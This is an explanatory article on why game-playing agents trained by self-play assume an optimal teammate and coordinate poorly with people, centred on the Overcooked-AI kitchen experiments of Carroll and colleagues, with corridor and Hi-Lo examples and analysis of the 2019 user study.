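# Assumed teammate optimality and the failure of self-play agents with human partners

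## Shared-reward games, self-play and the Overcooked kitchen

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play with or against copies of itself. It has produced programs that play competitive games such as chess, Go and poker better than any human. In cooperative games, where two players share one score, self-play agents usually do very well with their own copies but much worse with people. One common explanation is that these agents have learned to expect a partner who always does what is best for the team, which people often don't. This expectation is *assumed optimality*, whether a designer states it or the agent learns it in training.

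Much of the evidence comes from a cooking game, Overcooked-AI. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, to compare agents trained by self-play with agents trained alongside a model of human behavior. Overall, the agents trained with the human model were better teammates for people. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) is still motivated by the trouble self-play agents have with partners they have never met. The experiments rely on a few terms from game theory, which can be explained with an example of two people in a corridor.

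### Two people in a corridor

Two people walk toward each other in a narrow corridor, and each can step to their own right or left. If both step right or both step left, they pass. Otherwise, they bump into each other. Passing is worth 1 and bumping is worth 0.

| | Other steps right | Other steps left |
|---|---|---|
| **You step right** | 1 | 0 |
| **You step left** | 0 | 1 |

One number per cell is enough because both walkers get the same reward. A game in which all players receive the same reward is a *common-payoff game*.

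A *policy* is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. The corridor has only one situation, so a policy there is a single number, the probability of stepping right. In a longer game, a policy has to cover every possible position, including those that two good players would never reach. A *joint policy* is a combination of policies, one per player. It is *team-optimal* if it gives the team the highest expected reward, which is the reward averaged over chance. The corridor has two team-optimal joint policies, one in which both walkers step right and one in which both step left.

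But each walker controls only their own part of the joint policy, and how much that part earns depends on the other walker's. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the most with that partner's policy. If the other person is certain to step right, the best response is to step right. If the other person tosses a coin, both steps are equally good, because each earns an average reward of one half.

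In a French experiment that sent pairs of people toward each other down a narrow corridor, 81% moved to the right. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* repeated the set-up in a virtual corridor with participants in Switzerland, and pairs passed on the right more than 95% of the time. *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density Pedestrian Distributions* recorded people in Japan keeping to the left. Each habit is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both partners follow it. A visitor who follows the convention from home may bump into people who follow a different one.

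### What self-play maximizes

An artificial agent usually gets its policy by *reinforcement learning*. It starts out acting more or less at random, then adjusts its policy so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely. After millions of repetitions, it can play very skillfully. The agent learns only from reward, without being shown what to do, so its policy depends heavily on what it encounters during training, including its partner in a two-player game.

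Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the expected total reward when one player follows policy $\pi_1$ and the other follows $\pi_2$. (Researchers often count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, which changes nothing here.) In self-play the same policy fills both places, and training looks for

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi).$$

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the objective with a separate policy for each player and describe the agent as controlling both players during training. The two versions are equivalent if a single policy can condition on which player it is controlling.

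For an agent that will work with people, a different quantity matters. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, define it as the expected reward with a human drawn from the population of possible partners:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim P_H}\left[ J(\pi, \pi_H) \right].$$

Here $\pi_H$ is one person's policy, and $P_H$ is the unknown distribution of such policies, which describes how common each way of playing is.

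The corridor shows how far apart the two objectives can be. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of stepping right. With its own copy, it passes safely with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This reaches its maximum of 1 at both $p = 1$ (always right) and $p = 0$ (always left), so both policies get a perfect score in self-play. With strangers who step right with probability $h$, the agent passes with probability $ph + (1-p)(1-h)$. If $h$ is 0.81, as in the French corridor, the agent that always steps right succeeds 81% of the time and the agent that always steps left succeeds 19% of the time. More self-play could not have revealed this difference, because the self-play objective does not depend on $h$.

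The problem can arise even without human partners. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so two robots from separate runs crash half the time.

Self-play worked so well for chess and Go because they are two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, all optimal policies are interchangeable against an optimal opponent, so it hardly matters which one self-play finds. Human mistakes in chess also make the program's job easier, whereas in a common-payoff game they lower the agent's reward as well as the human's.

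Since $P_H$ is unknown, training for the second objective requires a substitute. A *human model* is any policy used in training or planning to stand for how a person would act. The simplest way to get one from data is *behavior cloning*, in which researchers record people playing, break the recordings into pairs of situation and action, and train a neural network to predict the action from the situation. This is ordinary classification and doesn't use reward, so the clone picks up people's detours and mistakes along with their good habits, which is an advantage in a human model. However, the clone can go badly wrong in situations that the recorded players seldom reached.

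### The kitchen

Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the 2016 video game *Overcooked*, extends the same kind of problem from the corridor's single step to hundreds of steps. Two chefs share a small grid kitchen, where dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The chefs put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 timesteps (ticks of the game clock), move the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served gives both players the same reward of 20, so this is a common-payoff game.

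At every timestep each chef picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay still, or "interact". Depending on the square the chef is facing, "interact" can pick up an onion, drop it in a pot, fill a dish or serve the soup. One soup takes nine interactions (six for the onions, then one each to take a dish, fill it and serve it), with walking in between. Both players see the whole kitchen, but none of the six actions lets them talk to each other.

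The chefs also get in each other's way. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that a chef cannot enter an occupied square, and that if both try to enter the same square at once, neither moves. The chefs therefore have to coordinate both their choice of subtasks and the movements that carry them out, which *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) treats separately. They can fail at choosing subtasks, by each fetching a dish when only one soup is cooking, or at movement, by getting stuck face to face in a passage.

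The five original layouts, which Carroll and colleagues designed mostly to bring out one kind of difficulty or the other, are these:

| Layout | The kitchen | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | Moving about without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One chef is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver soup | Dividing the work according to position |
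| Coordination Ring | A loop, with trips between the bottom left and top right corners | Getting past each other on the way round |
| Forced Coordination | Neither chef can serve a soup alone, and collisions are not an issue | Building a joint plan |
| Counter Circuit | A long way round from the onions to the pots | Finding a less obvious plan, passing onions over the counter |

Coordination Ring is roughly the corridor bent into a loop. The chefs can move clockwise or counterclockwise, as long as both go the same way. Forced Coordination is unusual because a chef with a hopeless partner earns nothing. In Cramped Room, by contrast, Carroll and colleagues estimate that one person working alone could earn roughly 220, or eleven soups, in a game of about 1,200 timesteps. A team may therefore get a respectable score in a layout like that with little teamwork.

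Scores also can't always be compared directly between papers. The 2019 experiments gave 20 points per soup and measured reward over 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) uses the same five layouts but gives 1 point per dish and runs each game for 1,000 timesteps. Ten soups would score 10 there, and the players would have two and a half times as long to make them.

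The agents also get help in training that human players do not. An agent acting at random will almost never complete nine interactions in the right order, so at first it would get no reward to learn from. Carroll and colleagues therefore added small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and filling the dish, and reduced them to zero as training went on. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) also rewards intermediate steps, giving 3 points for an onion in the pot and 20 for a delivered soup. Human players get a page of instructions. The one in *CooT* (2025) explains the arrow keys, the space bar and the cooking timer, and asks people to serve as many orders as they can. It does not tell them which chef should fetch the onions or which way round to walk, so they have to work that out with their partner.

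### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

In the corridor the two good outcomes are equally good. *Hi-Lo* is a common-payoff game with one change: two players gain only by choosing the same option, and one option pays both of them more. With the payoffs that Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, use in their calculations, it looks like this:

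| | Other chooses high | Other chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose high** | 2 | 0 |
| **You choose low** | 0 | 1 |

Nearly everyone who plays Hi-Lo chooses high, which seems obviously right, but standard game theory has difficulty justifying the choice. High is the best response to high, but low is also the best response to low, so knowing that both players are perfectly rational does not settle which to expect, as Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Theories of Team Agency*. *Team reasoning* solves this problem by having each player ask which combination of actions is best for us. Both players conclude that they should choose high, and each does her own part. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes the economist Michael Bacharach's definition, which says that a person team reasons if she "works out the best possible feasible combination of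 actions" for everyone on her team and "then does her part in it".

Another economist, Robert Sugden, described what this requires of a team member in a passage that *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* quotes. She must carry out her share of the plan without checking whether doing so helps, given what the others are actually doing. It has to be enough for her that the plan would succeed if everyone followed it. A self-play agent acts in much the same way, although its training need not involve anything like reasoning about a team. It plays its half of a joint policy that scored well when its copy played the other half. This is harmless in Hi-Lo, because the best plan is obvious and people follow it. A kitchen offers many plans, the best one can be hard to see, and a person may be too slow or unpracticed to carry it out, so the agent may do its part of the best plan when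 the human does not.

Carroll and colleagues give a small example from a kitchen like Asymmetric Advantages. The human is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent is facing a pot that still needs onions. The best plan is for the human to turn round and put an onion in that pot while the agent fetches a dish and delivers the soup. But the human, naturally, is about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes its partner is optimal will expect the human to turn back for the onion, and will keep walking toward its own dish dispenser. Both chefs are then fetching a dish for the same soup, and the other pot still needs an onion.

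## How self-play builds in an optimal partner

The agent in that kitchen could be a planner or could have been trained through self-play. The planner is easier to follow because the assumption of an optimal teammate is explicit in its method.

### Planning for both players

Carroll and colleagues built a planner of this kind for two of their kitchens. Before the game, it works out the best joint movements for every combination of starting squares and destinations. Then, at every timestep, it does the following:

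1. It finds the best joint plan for both chefs from the current state, choosing among subtasks such as "get an onion" and "serve the dish" and looking three deliveries ahead.
2. It takes the first action in its own half of the plan.
3. It observes what the partner actually did, throws away the rest of the plan and starts again.

This method is called *coupled planning with replanning*. The plans are only nearly optimal, because the planner ignores which way the chefs are facing and doesn't consider leaving things on counters.

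The roboticist Anca Dragan writes the same idea as a formula. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), she calls it the perfect collaboration model:

$$(u_R^*, u_H^*) = \arg\max_{u_R,\, u_H} R(x_0, u_R, u_H).$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the robot's and the human's sequences of actions, and $R$ is the total reward. The robot controls only $u_R$, but it plans as if it could choose $u_H$ too.

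Assuming that a human partner will act optimally works better than it sounds, provided the robot replans. Dragan describes an experiment in which 234 people and a robot avatar divided up a set of targets to visit as quickly as possible. One version of the robot planned once for both of them and stuck to its half, while another computed a new joint plan each time the person reached a target. Teams with the replanning robot finished significantly faster, and participants preferred it, especially at the beginning.

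But replanning corrects only for what the partner has already done, and each new plan still relies on the partner acting perfectly from then on. When the human chef steps toward the dishes, the planner works out the best plan from the new position, and that plan may well have the human turning back for the onion. The planner can therefore make the same wrong prediction at every timestep.

### A partner that improves along with the agent

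Self-play builds in the assumption of an optimal partner because the partner learns at the same pace as the agent. This happens without anyone specifying what the partner will do.

Suppose the agent can start a joint plan that pays 8 if the partner then does its part and 1 if it doesn't. If the partner does its part with probability $p$, starting the plan is worth

$$8p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 7p.$$

Early in self-play, the partner acts roughly at random. With two possible replies, $p$ is about one half and the plan is worth 4.5. But the partner is a copy of the agent, so it is learning too. Whenever the agent starts the plan, the copy gets 8 for one reply and 1 for the other, so $p$ climbs toward 1 and the value of the plan climbs toward 8. By the end of training, the partner hardly ever gives the wrong reply. The agent's policy now suits a reliable partner, and the early games have little influence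 on it.

Competitive self-play doesn't narrow in the same way. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains that each side in a zero-sum game keeps earning reward for finding weaknesses in the other, which keeps creating new situations. In a cooperative game, once the two copies have settled on a way of playing that neither can improve alone, they have no incentive to try anything else. Jha and colleagues found that self-play could still produce good partners for people when the kitchen varied from game to game, so the narrowing depends on the training environment as well as on the partner.

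Self-play trains an agent to work with a partner who plays as it does, and that partner is optimal only if training went well. Hu and colleagues note that self-play in cooperative games can settle on an inefficient way of coordinating. The agent is then trained for a partner who coordinates that way, and even a person with a better plan will act in ways it hasn't learned to handle.

One can check this implied expectation by using the agent's own policy to predict what people do. Carroll and colleagues did this with recordings from their human-AI games, and the self-play agents predicted human actions poorly. The agents often gave almost no probability to the action the person took, so the researchers had to set a minimum probability of 0.001 to keep such cases from overwhelming the calculation.

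### Training with a population

Even training with several partners can leave the assumption of an optimal teammate in place if the partners all learn together. Carroll and colleagues also trained a population of three agents, pairing each with the others. They regularly replaced the worst performer with a copy of the best one, slightly changing the copy's training settings. All three agents improved over the same period, so a skilled agent rarely met an unskilled partner.

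The members of such a population also tend to become alike. Suppose three walkers train with one another in the corridor, and two of them step right while the third steps left. The third bumps into everyone until it switches sides, and the other two gain nothing by switching. Soon all three step right, and the population has a single convention. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pick Your Battles* that agents who all train against one another become alike because they all have the same objective. They studied competitive games, where the pressure to become alike is presumably weaker because agents earn nothing for matching an opponent.

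Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided this by training 32 partners separately in self-play and then freezing them. A new agent learned to play with three snapshots of each partner, taken before training, when the partner reached half its final score, and at the end of training. When the new agent trained without the two earlier snapshots, its average fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7 with a model of human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. Training with only the 32 experts therefore prepared it poorly for a partner who makes mistakes. However, the early snapshots also led the new agent into a wider range of situations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning to expect mistakes.

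A more efficient way to keep mistakes in the training data is to add them on purpose. In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023) build the training partner by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions, so the partner keeps making mistakes no matter how good the agent becomes.

### Why a mistake helps in chess and hurts in the kitchen

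Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two small game trees, in which the agent moves first and the human moves second.

In the competitive tree, the agent wants a high number and the human wants a low one. The agent goes right, where it expects the human's best reply to leave it with 3. The human makes a mistake, so the agent gets 7 instead. In the cooperative tree, both players want a high number. The agent goes left because the human's best reply would give them both 8. The human makes a mistake here too, so they both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

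The reason is general. Self-play that converges reaches an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the second player's best policy is the one that leaves the first player with the least. If $U$ is the first player's expected reward, any other opponent policy $\pi_2$ therefore gives

$$U(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge U(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*).$$

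In a common-payoff game, the second player's best policy is also the best one for the first player, so the inequality turns round:

$$J(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \le J(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*).$$

In the competitive game, an agent at equilibrium is guaranteed at least the game's *minimax value*, the most that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. This holds even if the agent is wrong about how people play. In the cooperative game, by contrast, anything unexpected from the partner either leaves the score at its equilibrium level or lowers it.

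In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) measure this exposure as *vulnerability*, the score with the training partner minus the worst possible score with a new one. Vulnerability is 3 − 3 = 0 in the competitive tree and 8 − 1 = 7 in the cooperative tree.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computation would not guarantee that self-play works well with human partners, because there may be any number of workable conventions and people use only a few of them. An earlier self-play agent, DORA, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. In the full seven-player game, where players also need to cooperate, it played poorly with anyone except its own copies.

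Self-play doesn't guarantee a minimum score with human partners, but it can still help. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained language models by self-play on a negotiation game that they could make cooperative, competitive or anything in between. After training, the models scored 2.5 to 6 times higher than before with people, and 14 to 17 times higher with copies of themselves.

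### How reliable the partner has to be

A false belief about the partner does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Return to the joint plan that pays 8 or 1, and give the agent a safe option that pays $s$ whatever the partner does. The plan is worth $1 + 7p$, so it beats the safe option only if

$$p > \frac{s-1}{7}.$$

If the safe option yields 3, the partner has to do its part more than 2/7 of the time (about 29%) for the plan to be worth trying. If it yields 6, the threshold rises to 5/7 (about 71%). An agent that assumes $p = 1$ ignores these thresholds and tries the plan whenever $s$ is less than 8.

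If the partner does its part only half the time, the agent expects 8 but gets 4.5 on average. Trying the plan is still better than taking a safe option worth 3, even though the agent is badly wrong about its partner, but it yields 1.5 less on average than a safe option worth 6. Assuming an optimal partner does the most harm when the agent has a good alternative that doesn't depend on the partner.

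Long plans also require a more reliable partner than one might expect. If a plan needs seven correct steps from a person who gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds about 70% of the time, just below the 5/7 threshold. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them ruins the plan. In Overcooked, a mistake usually only delays the team by a few timesteps, so mistakes can do less harm there than in the tree.

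### Two parts of a drop in score

When a self-play agent scores 8 with its copy and 4.5 with a person, it is tempting to blame the agent for the whole difference. But some of it may be out of any agent's reach. Write SP for the self-play policy, H for the human's policy and BR for the best response to H. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$J(SP,SP) - J(SP,H) = \underbrace{J(SP,SP) - J(BR,H)}_{\text{human's limits}} + \underbrace{J(BR,H) - J(SP,H)}_{\text{wrong expectation}}.$$

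The part due to the human's limits remains even if the agent knows exactly how the person plays. The part due to the wrong expectation is what a better-informed agent could win back. With the partner who does their part half the time, the numbers are:

| | Safe option pays 3 | Safe option pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent with its copy, $J(SP,SP)$ | 8 | 8 |
| Best response with the human, $J(BR,H)$ | 4.5 | 6 |
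| Self-play agent with the human, $J(SP,H)$ | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Drop due to the human's limits | 3.5 | 2 |
| Drop due to the wrong expectation | 0 | 1.5 |

The total drop is 3.5 in both columns, but a different agent could have done better only in the second. A gap between self-play scores and scores with people is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the agent expected the wrong behavior from its partner.

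To estimate $J(BR,H)$, researchers have to train an agent with H itself, which would take far more games than a real person could play. Carroll and colleagues instead trained an agent with a *proxy human*, a human model that otherwise stood in for people only in tests. With the proxy, this agent scored lower than two self-play copies did together, but much higher than a self-play agent did with the same proxy, so both parts of the drop were present. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison into a standard test. It compares each agent's score with that of an approximate best response to the same partner, because a raw average does not account for how capable the partners are.

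These estimates attribute too much of the loss to the human's limits if training fails to find the true best response. The part due to those limits can even be negative if the self-play pair is not team-optimal. In one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the proxy human outscored the AI-only team. "Wrong expectation" is also a loose label, since it includes every loss a better policy would avoid, such as losses from an agent getting stuck in a situation it never met in training.

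### Skill, goals and plans

The term "optimal partner" conflates three assumptions: that the partner is skilled, wants the same thing as the agent, and has picked the same plan. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

People who share a score with an agent may not share its goal. In the 2019 user study, Carroll and colleagues noticed that in many games people mainly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. They excluded these games from the main analysis. People may also share the robot's goal without knowing that they do. Dragan lists this as a separate reason for people to depart from the joint plan.

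Skill and a shared goal also don't guarantee a shared plan. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested teams of four agents that start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different destination. The agents can be assigned to the destinations in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs, although all were skilled and had the same reward. Kang and colleagues raised the second score to 957 by adding training partners that lost points for entering certain states, which pushed those partners into different ways of doing the task.

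Replanning may resolve some disagreements over the plan. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) observes that when both players can see the whole situation, each can work out every team-optimal joint policy from the current state and play its part in one of them. They then fail only if their choices clash immediately, as when two people meet head-on and one steps to their right and the other to their left. If a person visibly starts on a different plan, the best plan from the new state may be the person's own.

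A lack of skill is harder to plan around, because it affects every later step as well. Dragan gives the example of a person who takes a mug from a robot with a comfortable grip, then has to change it to put the mug on a shelf. The person wants the same thing as the robot but looks only one step ahead. A robot that predicts this can hold out the mug so that the comfortable grip also works for the shelf. But Carroll and colleagues noticed that much of the coupled planner's trouble with the proxy human in Overcooked seemed to come from expecting a much slower partner to move optimally. Replanning at every timestep did not change that expectation.

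## The 2019 experiment: training with and without a human model

By 2019, teams of humans and agents trained by self-play or similar methods had done well in two competitive games, Dota and Capture the Flag. This gave researchers some reason to expect self-play agents to work well with people. But Carroll and colleagues suspected that these agents had helped mainly by being very good individual players, which doesn't require much coordination. Overcooked-AI let them test coordination more directly by comparing agents trained with and without a human model.

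Roboticists already knew that planning as if people were optimal was a mistake. When Carroll and colleagues submitted their work to NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, one reviewer objected that the idea was well studied and asked what was new. Another commented that a gain from a faithful human model is unsurprising in theory, since training with the wrong kind of partner is like training with the wrong rules. The researchers replied that earlier work had mostly used human models in planning, and that these models were worth studying in deep reinforcement learning too. The first reviewer found this reasonable, and according to the meta-review, the reviewers were content with the response.

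The result was also less predictable than the second reviewer suggested, because the experiment's human model was far from accurate. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns whatever earns reward with its training partner, including tricks that exploit the partner's quirks. Training with a crude model could easily have produced an agent that worked well only with that model.

### Two clones from one set of games

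Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs for about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded games that ended early or scored below a cut-off, which ranged from 150 in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. The cut-offs were meant to be roughly what one person could earn alone, but that can't be true in Forced Coordination, where the cut-off was 160 and one person alone earns nothing. This left between 12 and 17 games per layout, or 76 in total.

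They then split each layout's games at random into two groups and trained a behavior-cloning model on each group. They used one clone as the human model that agents could train with and kept the other, the proxy human, for testing. Each clone therefore learned from only six to nine games, although every game provided two examples of play, one from each chef.

The researchers gave the clone 64 hand-chosen numbers as input, such as the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest ready pot. With so little data, a clone that saw the whole kitchen might have memorized particular positions. The agents trained by reinforcement learning saw the full grid.

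The clones still sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three timesteps in the same place. In the first three layouts, most clones did about as well with their own copies as an average person, but they did significantly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The researchers trained five versions of each clone and picked one training model and one proxy by hand, looking for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training model because a real person would usually play better than a clone. But both clones were trained by the same method on games from the same pool, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training model was probably closer to the proxy than to any real person. Testing with the proxy therefore somewhat favors training with a human model.

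### The agents

Carroll and colleagues compared six kinds of agent:

| Agent | Where its policy comes from | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Reinforcement learning with its own copy | No |
| Population agent | Reinforcement learning in a population of three | No |
| Coupled planner | Replanning for both chefs at every timestep | No |
| Imitation agent | The training clone itself, playing as the agent | Yes |
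| Human-model agent | Reinforcement learning with the training clone as partner | Yes |
| Human-model planner | Planning around the training clone's predicted actions | Yes |

The human-model agent is the important one. During training, the clone's policy stays fixed, so the agent can treat the other chef as part of the kitchen, like a pot that happens to walk around. Its problem is then an ordinary one for a single learner:

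$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_{BC}),$$

where $\pi_{BC}$ is the clone's policy. If training succeeds completely, the result is a best response to the clone.

Training the agent with the clone from the start didn't work well in most layouts. A competent clone could already make soup on its own, and the agent tended to let it do so without ever becoming a good player. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. In Cramped Room, for example, the agent trained entirely in self-play for the first 500,000 timesteps and entirely with the clone after 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need the self-play phase, because both chefs have to work there to earn any reward.

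The winning method in this experiment thus includes a good deal of self-play. The human-model agent differs from the self-play agent mainly in its partner later in training.

The researchers estimated the best score available with the proxy by using an agent trained with the proxy itself and a planner that also had access to it. They called these results the "gold standard".

### Results with the proxy human

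Each reinforcement-learning method produced five agents from separate training runs, and each agent played 100 games of 400 timesteps with the proxy. The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners of their own kind but far worse with the proxy. The human-model agent did much better with the proxy than either and came closer to the gold standard. The imitation agent, which only copies mediocre human play, generally scored in between.

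Comparing the human-model agent with the imitation agent helps to show where the improvement came from, although one reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper thought imitation was the wrong comparison because the agent's job is to work with a human, not to act like one. Both agents used the same recordings. Copying the recorded players produced results far below the gold standard, and learning how to respond to them closed part of that gap. So the human data was more useful as a description of the partner than as an example for the agent to follow.

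The gold standard also separates the benefit of the human model from the cost of its errors. Write G for the gold-standard agent, M for the human-model agent, SP for the self-play agent and H for the proxy. Then

$$J(G,H) - J(SP,H) = \underbrace{J(M,H) - J(SP,H)}_{\text{gain from the human model}} + \underbrace{J(G,H) - J(M,H)}_{\text{cost of its errors}}.$$

Carroll and colleagues attribute the second term to differences between the training clone and the proxy. That seems right if both agents trained equally well, which is not guaranteed when they learn from different partners.

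Swapping the two chefs' starting positions changed the scores more in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the chefs have different jobs, than in the other kitchens.

### A planner with a slightly wrong model

The planners' results were less encouraging. The planners needed so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could run them in only two layouts, for 100 timesteps at a time. The team multiplied these scores by four to make them comparable.

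The coupled planner did better with its own copy than the self-play agents did with theirs, as expected, since it computes nearly optimal plans. Its score fell sharply when it was paired with the proxy, to far below the gold standard. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did much better. But the planner that used the training clone as its model often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, and scored little or nothing in those games.

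To keep the computation manageable, the researchers made every agent in the planning tests deterministic, so the same situation always led to the same action. Suppose the planner's route passes through a square where the proxy is standing, and its model predicts that the proxy will step aside, but the proxy stays where it is. If nothing else in the kitchen has changed, the planner faces the same situation at the next timestep, makes the same prediction and walks into the proxy again. This repeated error could lose the game even if the model were right almost everywhere else.

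The loops arose partly from the set-up. A little randomness would have broken many of them, and so would a planner that revised its model after seeing the partner fail to move. Still, the planning tests support a narrower conclusion than the reinforcement-learning tests do. They show that assuming an optimal partner hurts performance and that knowing the partner exactly improves it, but an approximate model of the partner was not good enough in these tests.

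### Sixty people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent: self-play, population or human-model. That left about 20 people per agent, but nobody brought habits learned with one agent to a game with another.

The human-model agent scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The kind of agent had a significant effect on score in an analysis of variance that controlled for layout and player position ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$). In pairwise comparisons, the human-model agent scored higher than the self-play agent ($p = .01$) and the population agent ($p < .01$).

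This test pools the five layouts, so it does not show an advantage in each one. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper pointed out that the error bars were clearly separate in only two. Another reviewer was concerned that the layouts seemed to come in a fixed order, which could let learning carry over from one to the next. Everyone in the user study had the same order, so this shouldn't favor any of the agents, but it makes the layouts harder to compare because people had more practice by the last one.

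The main analysis also leaves out 41 games: 15 with the population agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-model agent. Some were cut short or had a person who did nothing, and in others the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. Carroll and colleagues chose these games by inspecting them afterward, which is a little worrying because a person who gave up on an agent that didn't adapt might look much like one who never tried. When they included these games, the human-model agent still beat the population agent ($p < .01$), but its advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance ($p = .06$). The overall effect was also weaker, at $F(2,250) = 4.10$. The paper reports $p < .01$ for this effect, but that value of $F$ corresponds to a $p$ of about .018.

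In some cases, a person playing with the human-model agent did significantly better than two people playing together. Vitalab (2019), a research group that reviewed the paper, counted the starting positions separately and found that the agent and its human partner beat human pairs in 5 of 10 configurations. The group therefore found it inconclusive whether such agents can outdo a human teammate. The human pairs were also at a slight disadvantage because their scores came from the first 400 timesteps of longer games, so they had no reason to rush to deliver a last soup by timestep 400. Carroll and colleagues expect that this made little difference.

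The results with people varied with the quality of the clone in each layout:

| Layout | Recorded games | Training clone | Human-model agent with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | Good | Beat both other agents and human pairs |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | Good | The same in one position; in the other, it left most of the hard work to its partner |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | Good | Beat both other agents and human pairs |
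| Forced Coordination | 12 | Very poor | Less successful |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | Very poor | Less successful |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the method needs both a good clone and successful reinforcement learning. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone imitated people poorly, so the agent still trained for the wrong kind of partner. In one position of Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was fine but the reinforcement learning went badly. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results, and five layouts provide little evidence to test it.

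### Why the advantage shrank with people

The human-model agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. This is probably because the proxy was a clone very similar to the one used in training, so the training clone was a much better model of the proxy than of the people in the study.

The researchers guessed that people also learn to work around an agent's habits, which the proxy cannot do. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent that has picked up a soup always goes right and then down to the counter, even when the human is blocking the way in the top right corner and going down and then right would work just as well. The proxy does not learn from the resulting collisions, whereas a person soon works out where not to stand. This learning raises the self-play agent's score more than the human-model agent's, because the human-model agent has fewer rigid habits to work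 around.

Some of the difference in the size of the advantage could also be due to changes in the agents. After the user study, the researchers improved their training settings and updated the results with the proxy, but did not repeat the study with people. The two sets of results therefore come from somewhat different agents.

### Predicting what people do

If self-play agents fail because they expect the wrong behavior from their partners, their expectations should predict people's actions poorly. Carroll and colleagues tested this by using the agents' policies to predict people's actions in the user study. They ran the same test for the human-model agent, using the training clone's policy as the prediction because that agent expects its partner to act like the clone.

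They measured the errors by *cross-entropy*. If a model gave probability $q$ to the action that the person took, its penalty for that timestep is

$$-\ln q,$$

and the final figure is the average penalty. Guessing evenly among the six actions costs $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, every time. The minimum probability of 0.001 limits the penalty to about 6.9. The clones never gave the person's action a probability much below 0.01, so their worst errors cost about 4.6.

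On this measure, both clones predicted decently, while the self-play and population agents predicted poorly. Carroll and colleagues concluded that those agents did badly with people because their implicit model of the human was bad, and that the human-model agent did well because it had a better one.

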